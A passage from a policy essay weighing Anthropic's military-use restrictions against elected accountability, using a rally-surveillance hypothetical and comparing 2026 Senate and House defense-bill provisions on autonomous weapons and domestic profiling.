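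Pentagon officials signed the 2025 agreement with both of Anthropic's restrictions in force, so the accountable people had accepted them. Anthropic did not surprise them with the limits after becoming embedded. The officials were entitled to change their minds, but Thayer's complaint would much better fit a vendor that had hidden its conditions.

The accountability argument justifies refusing to buy from Anthropic, and perhaps removing Claude from military systems, but not cutting the company off from contractors' business "even if unrelated to the military", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the ban. Judge Lin wrote in her March ruling, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, that the measures did not appear to be directed at the government's stated security interests.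 In August she also ruled against final orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management, which have no combat role. If a company may decline the government's business, as Thayer allows, penalties on its other business make declining very expensive.

Accountability also requires someone outside the Pentagon to know what it is doing and to set rules for it. The Congressional Research Service observed in April 2026 that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models. Congress had mostly asked for notice of things such as changes to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. "Lawful" therefore covers nearly everything the department's own policies allow, and most of the disputed uses are secret.

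### The test of the rally list

A hard case for both sides would be an analyst who wants the names of everyone at a political rally, drawn from records on three million Americans that the agency bought lawfully.

Congress writes the surveillance laws, and its members know that agencies buy this kind of data. Some in both parties have objected, but the purchases remain legal. A lab that refuses to help is enforcing a rule that elected legislators have not adopted. The analyst may also have a good reason for the request, such as looking for a foreign agent who recruits at rallies.

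Amodei answers that the law was not written for what AI makes possible. If a person needs an hour to merge one American's records into a profile, three million profiles would take 1,500 analysts a full year. No agency could afford that, so no legislature needed to prohibit it, but a model removes the obstacle. Toh describes how AI lets agencies piece scattered data together into a picture of people's relationships, movements, habits and political views. Congress's silence about buying records is therefore equally poor evidence that it approves of the profiles or that it would ban them, and a lab that sets its own rule is substituting its guess for a decision by Congress.

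The other replies are weaker here than they were for weapons. Models merge records well, so a lab can't easily argue that its product is unfit for the job. Amodei's technical worry, that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended, would justify better controls but not a permanent ban. And if one lab refuses, the analyst can use another supplier's model, so the refusal does little for the people at the rally.

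But electoral accountability is also at its weakest in this case, because the people on the list do not know it exists. If the rally was for the opposition, the list could even help officials avoid being voted out. The argument that elected officials should decide is therefore much less persuasive for surveillance of voters than for the conduct of a war, which voters can see and punish a president for. Still, the remedy is an outside check on the agency, and a company's usage policy is a poor substitute for a statute, though it may be the only check available until Congress passes one.

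### Putting the limits in law

Limits set by statute would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it bought from, and they would not depend on any lab's leverage. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress urges Congress to write such limits into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy and spending levels. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress treats the act as must-pass, which makes it an attractive vehicle for legislation.

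The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on June 10, 2026. According to Liang, its AI provisions largely follow a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provisions also borrow from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

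The draft would ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, and would ban autonomous lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The second ban is narrower than it sounds, because the quoted phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each target, according to the Congressional Research Service.

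The committee did add some substantive requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, the system would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. Putting the directive's review process into law would also protect it from the rewriting that Trump ordered on June 5. But Liang notes that the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Overall, the draft endorses autonomous weapons and regulates them, while Anthropic refused to supply Claude for them at all.

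**Domestic monitoring.** The draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, Bloomberg Law reported. That goes further than the terms OpenAI added to its contract on March 2, which cover tracking, surveillance and monitoring but do not mention profiling. A department lawyer might deny that a single search is "tracking", but would find it much harder to deny that merging three million people's records creates profiles. Liang found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The committee's protections would also bind only the military and its agencies, so the FBI could still make the list.

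Two of the rival bills are S. 4113, by Senator Elissa Slotkin, and S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2. Gillibrand's bill is an example of more specific drafting. It defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to infer a person's or group's habits, movements, associations or routines. It has a separate term for dossiers, watchlists, scores and profiles organized around an identifiable individual, so a lawyer could not get around the bill by arguing that the analyst ran only one search.

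The bill classes AI analysis of people in the United States as a "high-consequence" use, along with autonomous weapons and support for lethal targeting. Before starting such a use, the Pentagon would have to test the system, review its legality and set up logs that investigators could audit. An under secretary or higher-ranking official would then have to approve the use in writing. Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic's limits, is an under secretary. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed each category of use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because each notice covers a whole category, the committees might be told about domestic analysis once and never learn of the rally.

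| | Weapon that selects its own targets | Profiles built from bought data | Who can enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red lines | Forbidden | Forbidden as mass surveillance | Anthropic, if it learns of a breach |
| OpenAI's published terms | Allowed unless law or policy requires human control | Deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans forbidden | OpenAI, by contract and perhaps by filter |
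| Senate committee's draft | Allowed with human judgment, testing and records | Profiling people in the United States forbidden | The Pentagon, under congressional oversight |
| Gillibrand's bill | Needs at least senior written approval | Needs at least senior written approval | The Pentagon, with notice to Congress |

### From the drafts to the final bill

The House's draft was always weaker. It told the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, and left the details to the department. The Senate's draft then stalled when a July 14 motion to begin debating it won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had only cleared a Senate committee.

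The final bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a draft on December 8. The limits described above are those the Senate committee approved in June, and the final text may narrow or omit them.

### What such laws would take from the labs, and what they would leave

A statutory limit would narrow what the "any lawful use" clause permits without any change to its wording. If profiling people in the United States became illegal for the military, every contract that allows "all lawful purposes" would exclude it, including contracts with suppliers such as xAI that have made no limits public. Labs would not have to coordinate their refusals, and the Pentagon could not get looser terms by switching suppliers. A lab that built a filter against profiling would be enforcing an act of Congress, so officials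 could hardly accuse it of imposing its own ideology.

In exchange, labs would lose part of their best argument for stricter limits. Amodei could say in February that the law had not caught up with surveillance. If Congress had debated autonomous weapons and allowed them subject to review, a lab that still refused would be disagreeing with the legislature, and the accountability argument against it would be stronger. The Senate's provisions would not require a lab to sell for a use that Congress had permitted, but the Pentagon could still make allowing that use a condition of the contract.

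Both chambers' bills also contain purchasing rules that could weaken a lab's control over its model. The rules would give the government broad default rights in software it buys, according to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. The House bill would apply them to nearly all software unless the supplier proved otherwise, and the Senate bill only to noncommercial products. A lab that paid to develop its own model could probably keep its rights under the House bill. The Senate bill would not cover an ordinary commercial model, but it might cover a special version for national security customers. If the Pentagon also obtained the weights, such rights could let officials train away refusals the lab had built in.

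A Senate provision listed by Field would require the department to publicly report its "other transaction agreements", the type of agreement it favors for AI work, as it does ordinary contracts. Outsiders could then see that a deal exists and what it costs, though probably not its terms.

The labs would still decide matters that no legislator has written about, such as whether a model is reliable enough for a task or which skills to teach the next one. They could also still negotiate limits on uses abroad, since a ban on profiling people in the United States would not cover people in other countries. The committee's draft, as Liang points out, does not prohibit AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, although Gillibrand's bill would.

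A statute would still be hard to enforce, because people who never learn that they are on a list cannot sue over it, and a supplier on a classified network usually cannot see the requests sent to its model. Congress has already required the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the assessments are not due until January 2028 and cover only systems with at least 500 users a year. A tool used by a few dozen analysts might never qualify. A lab with cleared engineers on site could be among the few outsiders able to notice a breach, and under a statute it could report the breach to an inspector general as a violation of law instead of arguing over its own policy.
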